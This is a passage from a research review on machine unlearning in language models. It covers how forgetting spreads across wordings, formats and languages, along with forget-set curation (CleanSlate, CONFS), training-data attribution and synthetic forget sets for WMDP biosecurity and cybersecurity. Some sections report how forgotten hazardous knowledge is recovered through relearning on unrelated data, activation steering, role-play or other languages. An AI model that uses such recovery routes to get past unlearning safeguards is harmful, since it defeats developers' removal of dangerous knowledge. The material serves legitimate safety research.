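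At the start of training, the retention loss has almost no gradient, since the model still matches its original self, and near the end the forgetting loss has almost none. JensUn++ therefore rescales the forgetting loss as it goes:

total loss = λ_f × α × (forgetting loss) + λ_r × (retention loss)

Here λ_f and λ_r are fixed weights, and α is the size of the retention gradient divided by the size of the forgetting gradient, both measured at the model's outputs. Finally, the method pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same type, so the model can't learn to refuse based on a question's form.

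Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget the Challenger disaster in two separate runs to see how much the training examples matter. One run used only direct forget questions and retain questions on related topics, as an earlier benchmark did. The other used all of SUITE's training data. The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that each model still revealed.

| Method | Narrow data: direct | Narrow data: direct or indirect | Narrow data: reverse | SUITE: direct | SUITE: direct or indirect | SUITE: reverse |
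|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the narrow forget set, NPO seems to work on the original questions, but the model still outputs 92% of the facts when the questions are reversed. Adding reversed questions to the forget set lowers that to zero, but this doesn't show that forgetting spreads, because the forget set now covers those questions. Indirect questions are a fairer test because neither forget set contains any. RMU fails on them with both datasets, but JensUn++ succeeds with both, so some methods do extend forgetting to questions that require an extra step of reasoning.

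The narrow data also caused over-forgetting. Accuracy on other facts about the shuttle fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%, depending on the method, with JensUn++ among those at 0%. When Peleg and colleagues asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to repeat, only the JensUn++ model answered correctly. The RMU model reacted to every capitalized "Challenger" but not to lowercase "challenger", so its forgetting depended more on the string of characters than on the subject.

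After JensUn++ was used with SUITE's full training data to unlearn all four topics one after another, the model revealed 3% of the facts in response to at least one question, compared with 14% for its predecessor JensUn and 29% for NPO. Average accuracy on the retain questions fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%. Questions in French and Spanish, role-playing and other tricks absent from training raised the share of facts revealed by at most two percentage points for any method. Accuracy on the facts closest to the forgotten ones still fell, from 44% to 39% in this model and from 39% to 29% in another.

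These are good results for one kind of spread, from the 25 facts per topic in the forget set to new ways of asking about those same facts. The test doesn't cover facts that the developer forgot to include, and for a dangerous capability that gap is more worrying. JensUn++ also trains the model to refuse, so a low score may reflect suppression rather than removal.

### How the original training data expressed the facts

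How far forgetting spreads also depends on how the model learned the facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, studied this with facts about invented people, so they controlled all the text about those people that the models were trained on. They trained several small models on either one wording or three wordings of each fact, then used gradient ascent or task vectors to remove facts. The forget sets used wordings the models hadn't been trained on, and the test used still other wordings, so a method could succeed only if forgetting spread from one wording to another.

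Wu and colleagues ran each unlearning method at many strengths and plotted how much retained knowledge survived as the model lost the target facts. They summarized each curve by the area under it, where 0.5 means that the model loses target and retained facts at the same rate. Unlearning was harder when the original training data included paraphrases of only the target facts, and easier when it included paraphrases of only the retained facts. When the data included paraphrases of both, unlearning worked better than when each fact had a single wording. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases lead a model to store knowledge in a more orderly way, which gives the unlearning method a clearer target, but they didn't test this mechanism directly.

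The researchers also trained models on paragraphs that combined several facts about a person, as an encyclopedia article does, and tried to remove one or a few facts from each paragraph. The score was close to 0.5 in all but one of the main comparisons, whereas facts learned separately usually scored around 0.6 or higher. Removing whole paragraphs worked better, and so did removing single facts when each had its own sentence. Someone who wants an AI company to erase their home address but keep a list of their published books is asking for the kind of removal that worked least well in these tests.

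Wu and colleagues recommend that developers paraphrase their training data and separate out any material that somebody may later want removed. This is practical for a company that trains an existing model on its own documents, but much less so for the web text behind a large model, where a hazardous fact may appear in thousands of documents alongside ordinary science. All the experiments used facts that the models had learned in a short round of additional training, so the findings may not apply to knowledge from the main training run.

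### Other question formats

People can also ask for a fact in a format that isn't in the forget set. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to remove what two models knew about 200 famous people. They then measured the probability of the right answer to ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions and questions with instructions to spell out the answer letter by letter.

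The table gives the percentage by which that probability fell in Llama-3-8B. Refusal training teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know. DPO, from which NPO derives, trains it to prefer such a reply to the true answer. Both used question-and-answer pairs, while gradient ascent and NPO used running text.

| Method | Ordinary question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter | Ordinary question on a retained fact |
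|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 49 | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| NPO | 47 | 53 | 20 | 17 | 6 |
| Refusal training | 58 | 34 | 6 | 19 | 48 |
| DPO | 49 | 27 | 4 | 12 | 33 |
| ROCR | 71 | 60 | 25 | 29 | 3 |

Among the four established methods, refusal training worked best on ordinary questions, the format it had trained on, but did almost nothing on multiple-choice questions about the same people. The last column helps explain the difference, because it shows that the model also became much less likely to answer ordinary questions about facts it was supposed to keep. Much of what it learned was to refuse questions in that format. Gradient ascent and NPO were less tied to a format, but they worked by lowering the probability of particular tokens. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter such as "A", and training on the forget set had not made that letter less likely.

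Ye and colleagues propose changing how the model represents the subject itself. Their method, ROCR, edits one MLP layer so that the activations for "Stephen King" become those for another person, such as Donald Trump, and later layers retrieve facts about the wrong man. On this model, ROCR did better than the other methods in every format and harmed retained facts least, but the probability of the right answer on multiple-choice questions still fell by only a quarter. The method also needs a name to redirect, which an ability such as persuasion doesn't have.

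The evidence on rewording within a format is mixed. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on different questions about the same claims. By contrast, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, unlearned facts with one question each and then asked three reworded versions, and average scores on the forgotten facts differed by less than four percentage points. Their facts had short, definite answers, such as a date or a place, and every rewording asked for the same answer. Scientific claims can be asked about in more varied ways, which may be why forgetting carried over less well.

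### Other languages

Writing a forget set in one language is much easier than covering the dozens that most models can answer in. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU's English questions about fictitious authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, then used questions in the same or another language to train it to reply "I don't know" about a few of the authors. Finally, they tested it in all five languages.

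A model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 out of 100 on the authors to be forgotten. Unlearning in English cut that score by 90 points. Unlearning the same facts in German cut the English score by 17 points, in Turkish by 16, in Russian by 13 and in Chinese by 7. A shared script seems to help forgetting spread, since Turkish is unrelated to English but uses the same alphabet. A shared language family also seems to help, since unlearning in Russian lowered the score more than unlearning in Chinese. However, these differences are small compared with the variation between forget sets.

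Apart from the language a model had learned the facts in, English was the most effective language for unlearning. Unlearning in English lowered the score of a German-taught model by 41 points and that of a Turkish-taught model by 55, though it had no effect on a Chinese-taught one. The Turkish result is odd because that model could answer only 11% of the questions in English. Xiang and colleagues explain it by knowledge shared across languages. A model may find the right fact in response to a German question and still fail to express it in German. When they asked the English-taught model questions in German but told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. Unlearning in a language the model handles poorly can therefore still affect facts it learned in another. They also recovered much of the forgotten knowledge by shifting the model's activations, so the unlearning that spread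 between languages had at least partly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

Three more papers report patchy transfer between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning mostly stayed in the language of the forget set, with some carry-over between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) says that earlier work found limited and inconsistent transfer from unlearning in English to other languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared three model families and found that forgetting often carried over between closely related languages, but was weaker between languages with different scripts and depended on the direction of transfer.

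Shao and colleagues got a different result when they taught Llama-3.1-8B recent facts in ten languages at once, unlearned some of them in a single language and tested in all ten. Before unlearning, the model answered 70% of the questions exactly right. After unlearning with NPO, it did so for 0.6% in the language of the forget set and 3.3% in the other nine. They call the forgetting incomplete because it was weaker in the other languages. But a model retrained without the facts scored 7%, presumably by guessing, so by the standard of data deletion, little was left to forget on average.

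Some language pairs did much worse than the average. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, answers in Bengali overlapped with the correct ones by only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, but after unlearning in Bengali, answers in English still overlapped by 0.519. A developer who tested only one direction could be badly misled about the other.

The forgetting also spread to facts that the model was supposed to keep. Each target fact had such a neighbor, for example a fact about Hurricane Milton for one about Hurricane Helene. After NPO, accuracy on the neighbors was 68% in the language of the forget and retain sets but 28% in the others, down from 70%. The retain set protected the neighbors only in its own language, so some of the apparent transfer to other languages was general damage. The rest of the disagreement with Xiang and colleagues probably comes from how the models learned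 the facts, since training on ten parallel translations may tie the languages together more closely than training in one.

Shao and colleagues also tried the opposite task, making the model forget a fact in one language while keeping it in the others. All six methods failed. In the other languages, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.81 to 0.18 or lower with every method. So these methods can't be relied on either to spread forgetting to other languages or to confine it to one.

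### Small forget sets that seem to be enough

One result seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a random 5% of a forget set could work as well as the whole set. They call such a subset a *coreset*. On WMDP's biology questions, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 28% with a random 5% of the forget set and to 31% with all of it. The MMLU score was 56.7% with the subset and 57.5% with the full set. Results were similar with NPO, on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and in tests that used news articles and the Harry Potter books. More sophisticated ways of choosing the 5% did little or no better than random selection.

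The subsets needed more training. RMU normally goes through its forget set once, but with 1% of the data it needed more than 70 passes to reach a comparable score. With enough passes, a small sample of biology papers spoiled the model's answers across a whole test, even though the sample contained none of the test questions. The forgetting therefore spread beyond the forget set, which suggests that a developer may not need anything close to a complete forget set.

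Pal and colleagues had a language model pick out the words in each subset that were most closely tied to biosecurity, deleted everything else and ran unlearning on the remaining words. These word lists achieved most of the effect of the full text. The resulting model produced gibberish when given the beginning of an ordinary medical passage about bacteria in urine samples, as did the models unlearned on the subset and on the full set. RMU seems mostly to teach a model to break down when its input contains certain vocabulary. WMDP's questions are full of that vocabulary, so unlearning on a small sample easily disrupts the model's answers to them.

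The RMU results on the Challenger disaster fit this reading. The capitalized name triggered the method's effect, but the model still gave most of the facts when a question avoided that name. The two experiments used different models and subjects, so the evidence is only suggestive. A direct test would be to ask WMDP's questions again in words that don't appear in the forget set.

Pal and colleagues lean toward thinking the benchmarks are easy. They think the documents in these forget sets are so similar that most add nothing new, and they expect the effect would shrink if the examples were independent. The random-answer experiments partly support them, because ten times as many examples again made little difference on average. But forgetting often failed to spread with either number. The number of examples seems to matter less than whether they share with the test inputs whatever features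 the method ends up relying on. A random 5% of WMDP's biology papers still samples every part of that collection. If a developer's papers all concern viruses, the fact that a subset works as well as the whole gives no reason to expect the model to forget about toxins too.

Models unlearned with small forget sets withstood one kind of adversarial prompt about as well as those unlearned with larger sets. But when Pal and colleagues trained the models on 600 unrelated examples, such as grade-school math problems, the hazardous knowledge returned in all of them, and in some cases it returned faster and more fully in those unlearned with small sets.

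### Typical and unusual training examples

How far forgetting spreads also depends on whether the forget examples resemble the rest of the training data. Examples that don't are "out-of-distribution" in another sense. Unlearning typical examples damaged Baluta and colleagues' translation model more than unlearning unusual ones, which were random strings of ten letters and digits. They added 512 of these strings and 512 ordinary sentence pairs to the training data once each, another 512 of each kind ten times, and another 512 of each kind a hundred times.

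Unlearning one random string had little effect on the others, because random strings have nothing in common for a weight change to affect. After a full pass over the forget set, the model still assigned noticeably higher probability to these strings than to comparable strings it had never seen. Unlearning one sentence pair helped erase the others, so the same number of steps was more than enough to erase them.

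Baluta and colleagues then found that as the model unlearned sentence pairs it had seen a hundred times, it also forgot similar pairs that it had seen once and that weren't in the forget set. Its results on similar sentences from outside the training data hardly changed. Forgetting therefore spread mainly to other pairs the model had memorized, and Baluta and colleagues think this explains the decline in translation quality. The explanation isn't complete, because the quality score comes from sentences outside the training data.

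The researchers used one model with 220 million weights and plain gradient ascent without a retain set, and they suggest that a retain set might be necessary. Stopping training earlier also helped, leaving the model's predictions on the forgotten sentences closer to those of a model that had never seen them. But a developer who wants to remove an ability, not just particular records, usually has to work with typical examples of it, and forgetting may spread quickly from these without reaching the dangerous part of the ability.

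## What happens when nobody knows which training data to forget?

Researchers who test unlearning usually know exactly what the model should forget, because they chose the forget set themselves. A real request only describes what to forget. For example, a music publisher may ask a company to stop its chatbot from reproducing a song. An unlearning method needs passages of text to train on, but the publisher can't tell which of the billions of training documents the model learned the lyrics from, and often the company can't either. Somebody therefore has to turn the request into examples. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) calls this step *forget set curation* and introduces a benchmark, CleanSlate, to test it.

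### What CleanSlate asks for

CleanSlate contains 4,616 songs from the American Billboard charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain texts. Each request names up to 50 works that a model can partly recite. After unlearning, the model should no longer recite those works, but it should recite all the others as well as before. It should still answer questions about what the works contain, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

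To find out what a model can recite, a program moves through each work ten characters at a time. At each position it gives the model 100 characters as a prompt and computes the probability that the model continues with exactly the next 100. If x is the prompt and z₁ to zₙ are the tokens of the true continuation, that probability is

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

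A passage counts as *extractable* if this product is at least 0.001, meaning that 1,000 tries of the prompt would produce at least one exact copy on average. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because for a continuation of 25 tokens the model must give the right tokens a typical probability of about 76% each. A work can appear in a request if at least 5% of its passages are extractable. For Llama-3.1-8B, 599 of the 8,513 passages in the 50 requested works were extractable before unlearning.

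### How a song spreads through the training data

A song's words appear in many places besides the lyrics page that would be the obvious forget set. Jha and colleagues searched a sample of training text for word sequences from "Never Gonna Give You Up". Matches of at least five words covered 94% of the song, and matches of at least 25 words covered 56%. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics sites, the researchers found the words in a computer program, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming forum answer that used them as filler, and a sandwich review. Lyrics can also spread very quickly. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on December 31, 2024, and a snapshot of the web from January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics, with some long passages appearing more than 10,000 times.

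New works also reuse text from older writing. About 20% of "Red Terror", a 2025 song by The Weeknd, matches sequences of seven or more words in earlier text, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Other new songs share idioms and religious phrases with older documents. If a curator leaves these older documents out of the forget set, the model may still be able to produce the shared lines, but including them may make the model forget the poem.

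The passages of a song that can be extracted from a model tend to be those with the most matches in its training data, such as the chorus. Jha and colleagues treat this as a clue rather than proof of cause, since a match doesn't show that the model learned anything from that document, and models sometimes complete text that has no exact match in their training data.

### What search-based forget sets achieve

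In CleanSlate, a program called a *curator* takes the request, the text of the requested works and a large collection of documents, and returns a forget set. An unlearning method then trains the model on that set, and the researchers count how many passages from the requested works, and how many from all the others, can still be extracted from the model.

Jha and colleagues tested three curators that search for matching text. Two use BM25, a standard keyword search that gives extra weight to rare words, on different collections. The third looks for the longest exact matches. The collections come from the published training data of the Olmo 3 models, two of the six models tested. A fourth curator returns the test passages themselves. Nobody could use it in practice, but it shows what would happen if the search were perfect. The retain set was always the same 1,646 Wikipedia passages.

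With SimNPO, the search-based forget sets cut extractable passages by an average of about 21% in the requested works and by 23% to 26% in the works to be kept. The training therefore made the models somewhat worse at reciting text in general, not the requested works in particular. In Llama-3.1-8B, the works to be kept lost more than half of their extractable passages, while the requested works lost less than 30%. Olmo-3-7B hardly changed, even though the curators searched part of its own training data. Only Olmo-3-32B, the largest model, lost clearly more passages from the requested works (about 44%) than from the works to be kept (34%).

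Using the test passages as the forget set removed 99% of the extractable passages from the requested works, but also 86% of those from the works to be kept. Average scores on six general tests fell by 5.5 points, and by 10.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the jump from 21% to 99% may come from the amount of training, because the curators supplied different numbers of examples. For Olmo-3-32B, the test passages made 67,323 examples, while keyword search produced at most 6,381.

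A forget set that gives a weak result with one method may still be useful with another. Jha and colleagues tested the same forget sets with SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself after lowering that copy's scores for the correct tokens in the forget set. The table gives the average reduction in extractable passages for three of the models, first in the requested works and then in the works to be kept.

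| Forget set | SimNPO (%) | UNDIAL (%) | RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, main training data | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| Keyword search, later training data | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact matches, later training data | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| The test passages | 100 / 84.9 | 100 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

The forget sets in the first row produced 10.5%, 98.2% or 32.8% forgetting, depending on the method. Documents found by a simple keyword search are evidently enough to stop nearly all recitation of the requested works. But no combination in the table is selective, and UNDIAL also stopped most recitation of the other works.

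The contrast between SimNPO and UNDIAL may come partly from their settings. SimNPO went through each forget set once, with the forgetting loss at one-eighth of full weight, while UNDIAL went through it twice at full weight. RMU's 32.8% is the average of a 97% reduction in Llama-3.1-8B and almost no change in the other two models. Even the 97% reduction was hardly a success, because Llama's score on grade-school math problems fell from 51% to 2%.

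Jha and colleagues suspect that models forget works they should keep because those works share language with the requested ones. When the forget set consisted of the test passages and the method was SimNPO, the other songs lost 99.5% of their extractable passages and the other books lost 67%. This fits that explanation, since songs repeat one another's phrases far more than books do. However, a request for 50 works contains only one or two books on average, so the forget sets were almost entirely lyrics, while the retain set contained none. A model could reduce both the forget loss and the retain loss by learning not to recite songs in general, and nothing in the training discouraged that. Peleg and colleagues' results on the Challenger disaster suggest that a retain set with lyrics from other songs might have better protected the songs that were meant to be kept.

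### From lyrics to skills

Exact text, such as song lyrics, is unusually easy to specify. The publisher can supply the lyrics, a search engine can look for them, and anyone can check whether an output matches. A skill such as finding software vulnerabilities has no reference text and also draws on ordinary programming lessons, so a forget dataset should be harder to curate for a skill than for a song.

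CleanSlate's percentages for songs don't carry over to skills, where the results could be better or worse. To stop a model from reciting a song, a method only has to disturb the probabilities of a few exact tokens, which might leave a skill intact. But examples of one skill may have more in common than two songs do, so a curator might not have to find most of them. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, a random 5% of the WMDP forget set worked about as well as the whole set, which gives some support to this second possibility.

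In CleanSlate, forgetting spread beyond the target passages even when the forget set contained exactly the passages the model should stop producing. Similarly, even a perfect collection of examples of a skill may not limit forgetting to that skill.

### When a request doesn't match what the model memorized

CleanSlate begins with works that the model is known to recite, but someone who asks a company to delete their personal details usually can't check which details the model has memorized. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the request can then go wrong. The forget set can leave out facts that the model memorized (*under-unlearning*) or include facts that it never learned (*out-of-knowledge unlearning*).

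They tested both mistakes with 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. For each author, they taught Llama-2-7B-Chat ten facts and requested the removal of only five. In a second version, the request also included five facts the model had never seen. They then ran gradient ascent for 60 steps. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the right answers.

| Facts | Before | Request: 5 memorized facts | Request: the same 5 plus 5 never seen |
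|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Memorized but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors, to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The first request lowered the probability of the omitted facts to 0.624, but the probability of facts about different authors fell almost as far. The omitted facts became less probable because the whole model was getting worse, and there was little sign that forgetting had spread to them from other facts about the same person. Even if a model forgets a person's birthplace however the question is worded, it may still answer questions about their father's job.

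Adding the five never-seen facts barely changed forgetting of the memorized facts in the request, but lowered the probability of the facts to be kept from 0.658 to 0.412. To explain this, Kim and colleagues split the damage into two parts. Let F be the forget set, M the facts in it that the model memorized and N those it never saw, with |F|, |M| and |N| for their sizes. Let g_M, g_N and g_R be the average gradients of the ordinary training loss on M, on N and on the retained facts R. For one small step of gradient ascent with step size η,

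change in retained loss ≈ η × (|M|/|F|) × (g_M · g_R) + η × (|N|/|F|) × (g_N · g_R)

The dot products measure overlap, as in the model with three weights. The first term is the damage from removing facts the model had learned, and the second is the damage from trying to remove facts it had never seen, which achieves nothing. If M and N are equally large and g_N overlaps with g_R three times as much as g_M does, the never-seen facts cause three-quarters of the damage. In the experiment, g_N overlapped with g_R much more than g_M did throughout training. Kim and colleagues reason that the gradient for a memorized fact targets something specific, whereas the gradient for an unknown fact has no such target and interferes with whatever the model uses to answer questions in general.

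The size of the gradients probably matters too. For a token with probability *p*, the gradient of the ordinary loss includes the factor 1 − *p*, which is 0.005 for a token the model predicts with 99.5% confidence and 0.7 for one it predicts with 30% confidence. Facts the model hasn't learned therefore produce the largest gradients. NPO wouldn't prevent this at the start, because it shrinks the gradient only as a probability falls below its original value.

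The formula describes one small step, and these runs used plain gradient ascent without a retain set, which tends to cause general damage anyway. But Kim and colleagues found the same order in larger forget sets produced by three automatic procedures. The loss on retained facts rose by 3.53 when 91% of the requested facts were outside the data the model had learned, by 0.31 when 68% were, and by 0.11 when 54% were.

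### Asking the model what it knows

Kim and colleagues' remedy, called CONFS, gets the forget set from the model itself and requires no access to the training data:

1. The program gives the model a person's name and asks for everything it remembers about them, five times over.
2. GPT-4o, a second language model, breaks the answers into single facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Trump – university – Wharton School".
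3. The program asks the model for further details that those facts suggest, such as the degree, and GPT-4o turns all the facts into questions and answers.
4. The model answers each question five more times. A third model checks the answers for contradictions, and the program discards facts that the original model doesn't state consistently.

The last step tests whether the model's answers are consistent, not whether they are true. If the model always gives the same wrong birthday, that birthday goes into the forget set, because users would still see it.

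On TOFU, gradient ascent with the CONFS forget set lowered the probability of correct answers about the target authors from 0.99 to 0.37, and about retained authors to 0.62. An older procedure, which prompts the model for question-and-answer pairs on broad themes, lowered the probabilities to 0.39 for target authors and 0.37 for retained authors, so CONFS did far less damage for about the same forgetting. The original TOFU questions produced more forgetting, lowering the target probability to 0.30, but they also lowered the retained probability to 0.33. With gradient difference, however, CONFS did worse than the original questions at both forgetting the target authors and preserving knowledge of the retained ones.

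The forget sets were incomplete. By a strict comparison, CONFS recovered 38% of the 400 original question-and-answer pairs, and 43% of its own 300 pairs matched an original. Its consistency check removed more than half of the candidates without losing any of the matches that counted toward the 38%. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because an original answer may combine several facts that CONFS lists separately. For more than half of the missing pairs, CONFS recovered at least one of the component facts. Still, it missed many facts altogether, and Kim and colleagues' own experiment suggests that making a model forget the recovered facts won't make it forget the missed ones.

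CONFS covers facts about named people and things, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that procedural knowledge would need a different approach. A model can't list its ability to write persuasively the way it can list facts it has memorized about an author. Dangerous subjects are also difficult, because a model trained to refuse questions about weapons is unlikely to list facts about them.

### Tracing a behavior to its training data

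A developer could avoid much of this guesswork by finding out which training examples actually produced a behavior. This is called *training data attribution*, and its best-known tool is the *influence function*. It estimates how much the loss on an output q would rise if the developer retrained the model without the training example z:

influence of z on q = g_q · (H⁻¹ g_z)

Here g_q and g_z are the gradients of the loss on q and on z, and H, the *Hessian*, is a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is rarely true of neural networks.

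*Datamodels* are a more direct method. Researchers train many models on different random subsets of the data, record how each one behaves, and fit a formula that predicts behavior from the examples included. The formula is based on real retraining, but no developer could retrain a frontier model hundreds of times. Even checking a less demanding method this way takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours on such checks. *STRIDE* (2026) used 256 subsets of the training data for each model size, and its largest model had 1.4 billion weights and 18 billion tokens of training data. The full Olmo 3 collection, which Jha and colleagues sampled, has about 6 trillion tokens, some 330 times as many.

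Influence functions are getting easier to compute for large models. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) computed them for a model with 70 billion weights by storing each example's gradient in compressed form. Their smallest index took 334 gibibytes and handled 1,000 queries in under four minutes. But it covered 3.8 million examples from the model's later training, not the main training data. Building an index for a whole training corpus would require computing a gradient for every example, which would take roughly as much computation as going through the training data once more. A rich company might pay for that if the results were reliable.

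However, these methods may be unreliable. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on English Wikipedia and searched for the training sentences that taught them facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Only 19% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact mentioned both the subject and the answer, while 66% mentioned just one of them. A forget set of these sentences would include many that merely mention Paris. The method worked better for some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top results contained the relevant construction.

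Repetition also makes it harder to find the responsible documents, and songs and well-known facts are repeated many times in training data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible. An established method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but less than 10% when 50 documents stated it in different words. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced its success to almost nothing. Keyword search did well throughout, but only because every invented fact had a distinctive name.

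Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the factor 1 − *p* in the gradient, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Once a model has learned a fact, *p* is close to 1 for the words that state it, so those words produce hardly any gradient and the rest of the document outweighs them. The share of right documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when the researchers removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. These fixes are real progress for facts, but they have not yet been tested on a full training corpus.

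Choosing documents by their individual scores may not produce a good forget set, even if the scores are accurate. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that the effect of removing a group of documents isn't the sum of their scores, since one document can make up for the loss of another. They cite an experiment in which researchers ranked documents by their influence on a small model's toxic language. Training without the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Training without the top half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

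*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on skills. It trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, and the models were tested on problems that add and then multiply, so they had to go beyond their examples. The paper scored training data with a method that traces the loss back through every training step. Scores for the whole run predicted the effects of removing data little better than chance, but scores over stretches of 100 steps predicted them very well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 in the larger model. However, a ranking of individual pieces of text from one training run barely carried over to another run on the same data, with correlations below 0.1.

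The kinds of data were more consistent. When Lee and colleagues removed worked examples from a later stretch of the larger model's training, it solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. Part of this difference may be due to format, since the worked examples were laid out like the test. For a developer, the result suggests looking for types of document instead of individual documents. Lee and colleagues could do so easily because they had written the arithmetic data themselves and sorted it into four types, but nobody has a similar list of types for persuasion.

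Developers could also keep track of sources from the beginning. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes software that records where each piece of a dataset came from, so that a developer can later find everything by a particular author. In a small test with one model and three authors, the records identified text that the model had memorized, but some of it could still be extracted after unlearning. The researchers attribute this to the model having absorbed the knowledge beyond the boundaries of individual records. The software can't add this history to datasets that already exist.

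## Can generated or incomplete examples replace a full forget set?

Generated or incomplete examples can sometimes replace a full forget set, but a person still has to specify in some way what to remove. Because finding everything relevant in the training data is so difficult, researchers have tried having language models write the examples, using a model's own ability to recognize a subject, working from a fraction of the bad data, and using no forget data at all.

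### Synthetic textbooks

The forget sets that accompany the WMDP benchmark took a lot of expert work. The team first drew up a threat model, which describes how somebody might misuse the knowledge, and used it to choose subfields and kinds of knowledge. Then they looked for good databases and picked out the relevant documents. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that such curation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and doesn't identify which sources to use for the next subject.

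Their alternative needs only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity":

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, lists 10 subdomains of the subject.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. This makes 800 bullet points.
3. It writes five textbook-style chapters for each bullet point, or 4,000 chapters in all.
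4. A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

Zhu and colleagues compared these textbooks with the experts' forget sets and with two cheaper sets. GPT-4o-mini made both of these, one by picking out relevant passages from large public text collections and the other by listing key facts about the subject. In cybersecurity, they also tested CTFTime, a set that other researchers had scraped from relevant sources and filtered by length or keywords. They unlearned each set from two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using three methods. These were RMU; representation rerouting (RR), which, like RMU, alters activations; and ELM, which the next part of this section explains.

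The table averages results over all six combinations of model and method. Accuracy is the percentage of WMDP questions answered correctly, and guessing would score 25%. General ability is the average percentage change in scores on grade-school math, trivia and MMLU.

| Forget set | Biosecurity accuracy (%) | General ability (% change) | Cybersecurity accuracy (%) | General ability (% change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
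| None | 69 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| Expert-made | 34 | −5 | 26 | −10 |
| Synthetic textbooks | 38 | −9 | 27 | −4 |
| Filtered from existing text | 37 | −17 | 33 | −10 |
| List of key facts | 54 | −4 | 31 | −2 |
| CTFTime | – | – | 29 | −23 |

The textbooks came fairly close to the experts' sets in both subjects. The filtered text removed about as much biosecurity knowledge as the textbooks but did twice as much damage to general ability. In cybersecurity, the textbooks and the experts' set did about equal damage if we exclude one combination, RR on Mistral, in which the experts' set cut the math score from 50% to 4%.

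Some failures also don't show up in the averages. With RMU on Llama, biosecurity accuracy was still 49% after unlearning with the textbooks, compared with 28% with the experts' set, and the list of key facts had no effect.

Variety in the examples may be part of why the textbooks work. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the bullet points, the chapters repeated one another more, and the overall score for biosecurity, which weighs forgetting and retention equally, fell from 17.8 to 13.5. The cybersecurity score didn't change. The generator also doesn't have to be a strong model. Mistral's textbooks worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, though Llama did worse with its own biosecurity textbooks.

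Textbooks about the Harry Potter novels even worked better than excerpts from the novels. With RMU on Llama, the textbooks lowered accuracy on questions about the novels from 76% to 26%. The excerpts lowered it only to 37%, and also cut the math score from 75% to 21%. But the test questions are about what happens in the novels, which a textbook discusses more directly than a page of the story does. The test doesn't measure whether the model can still recite the novels, which a publisher would probably care about most.

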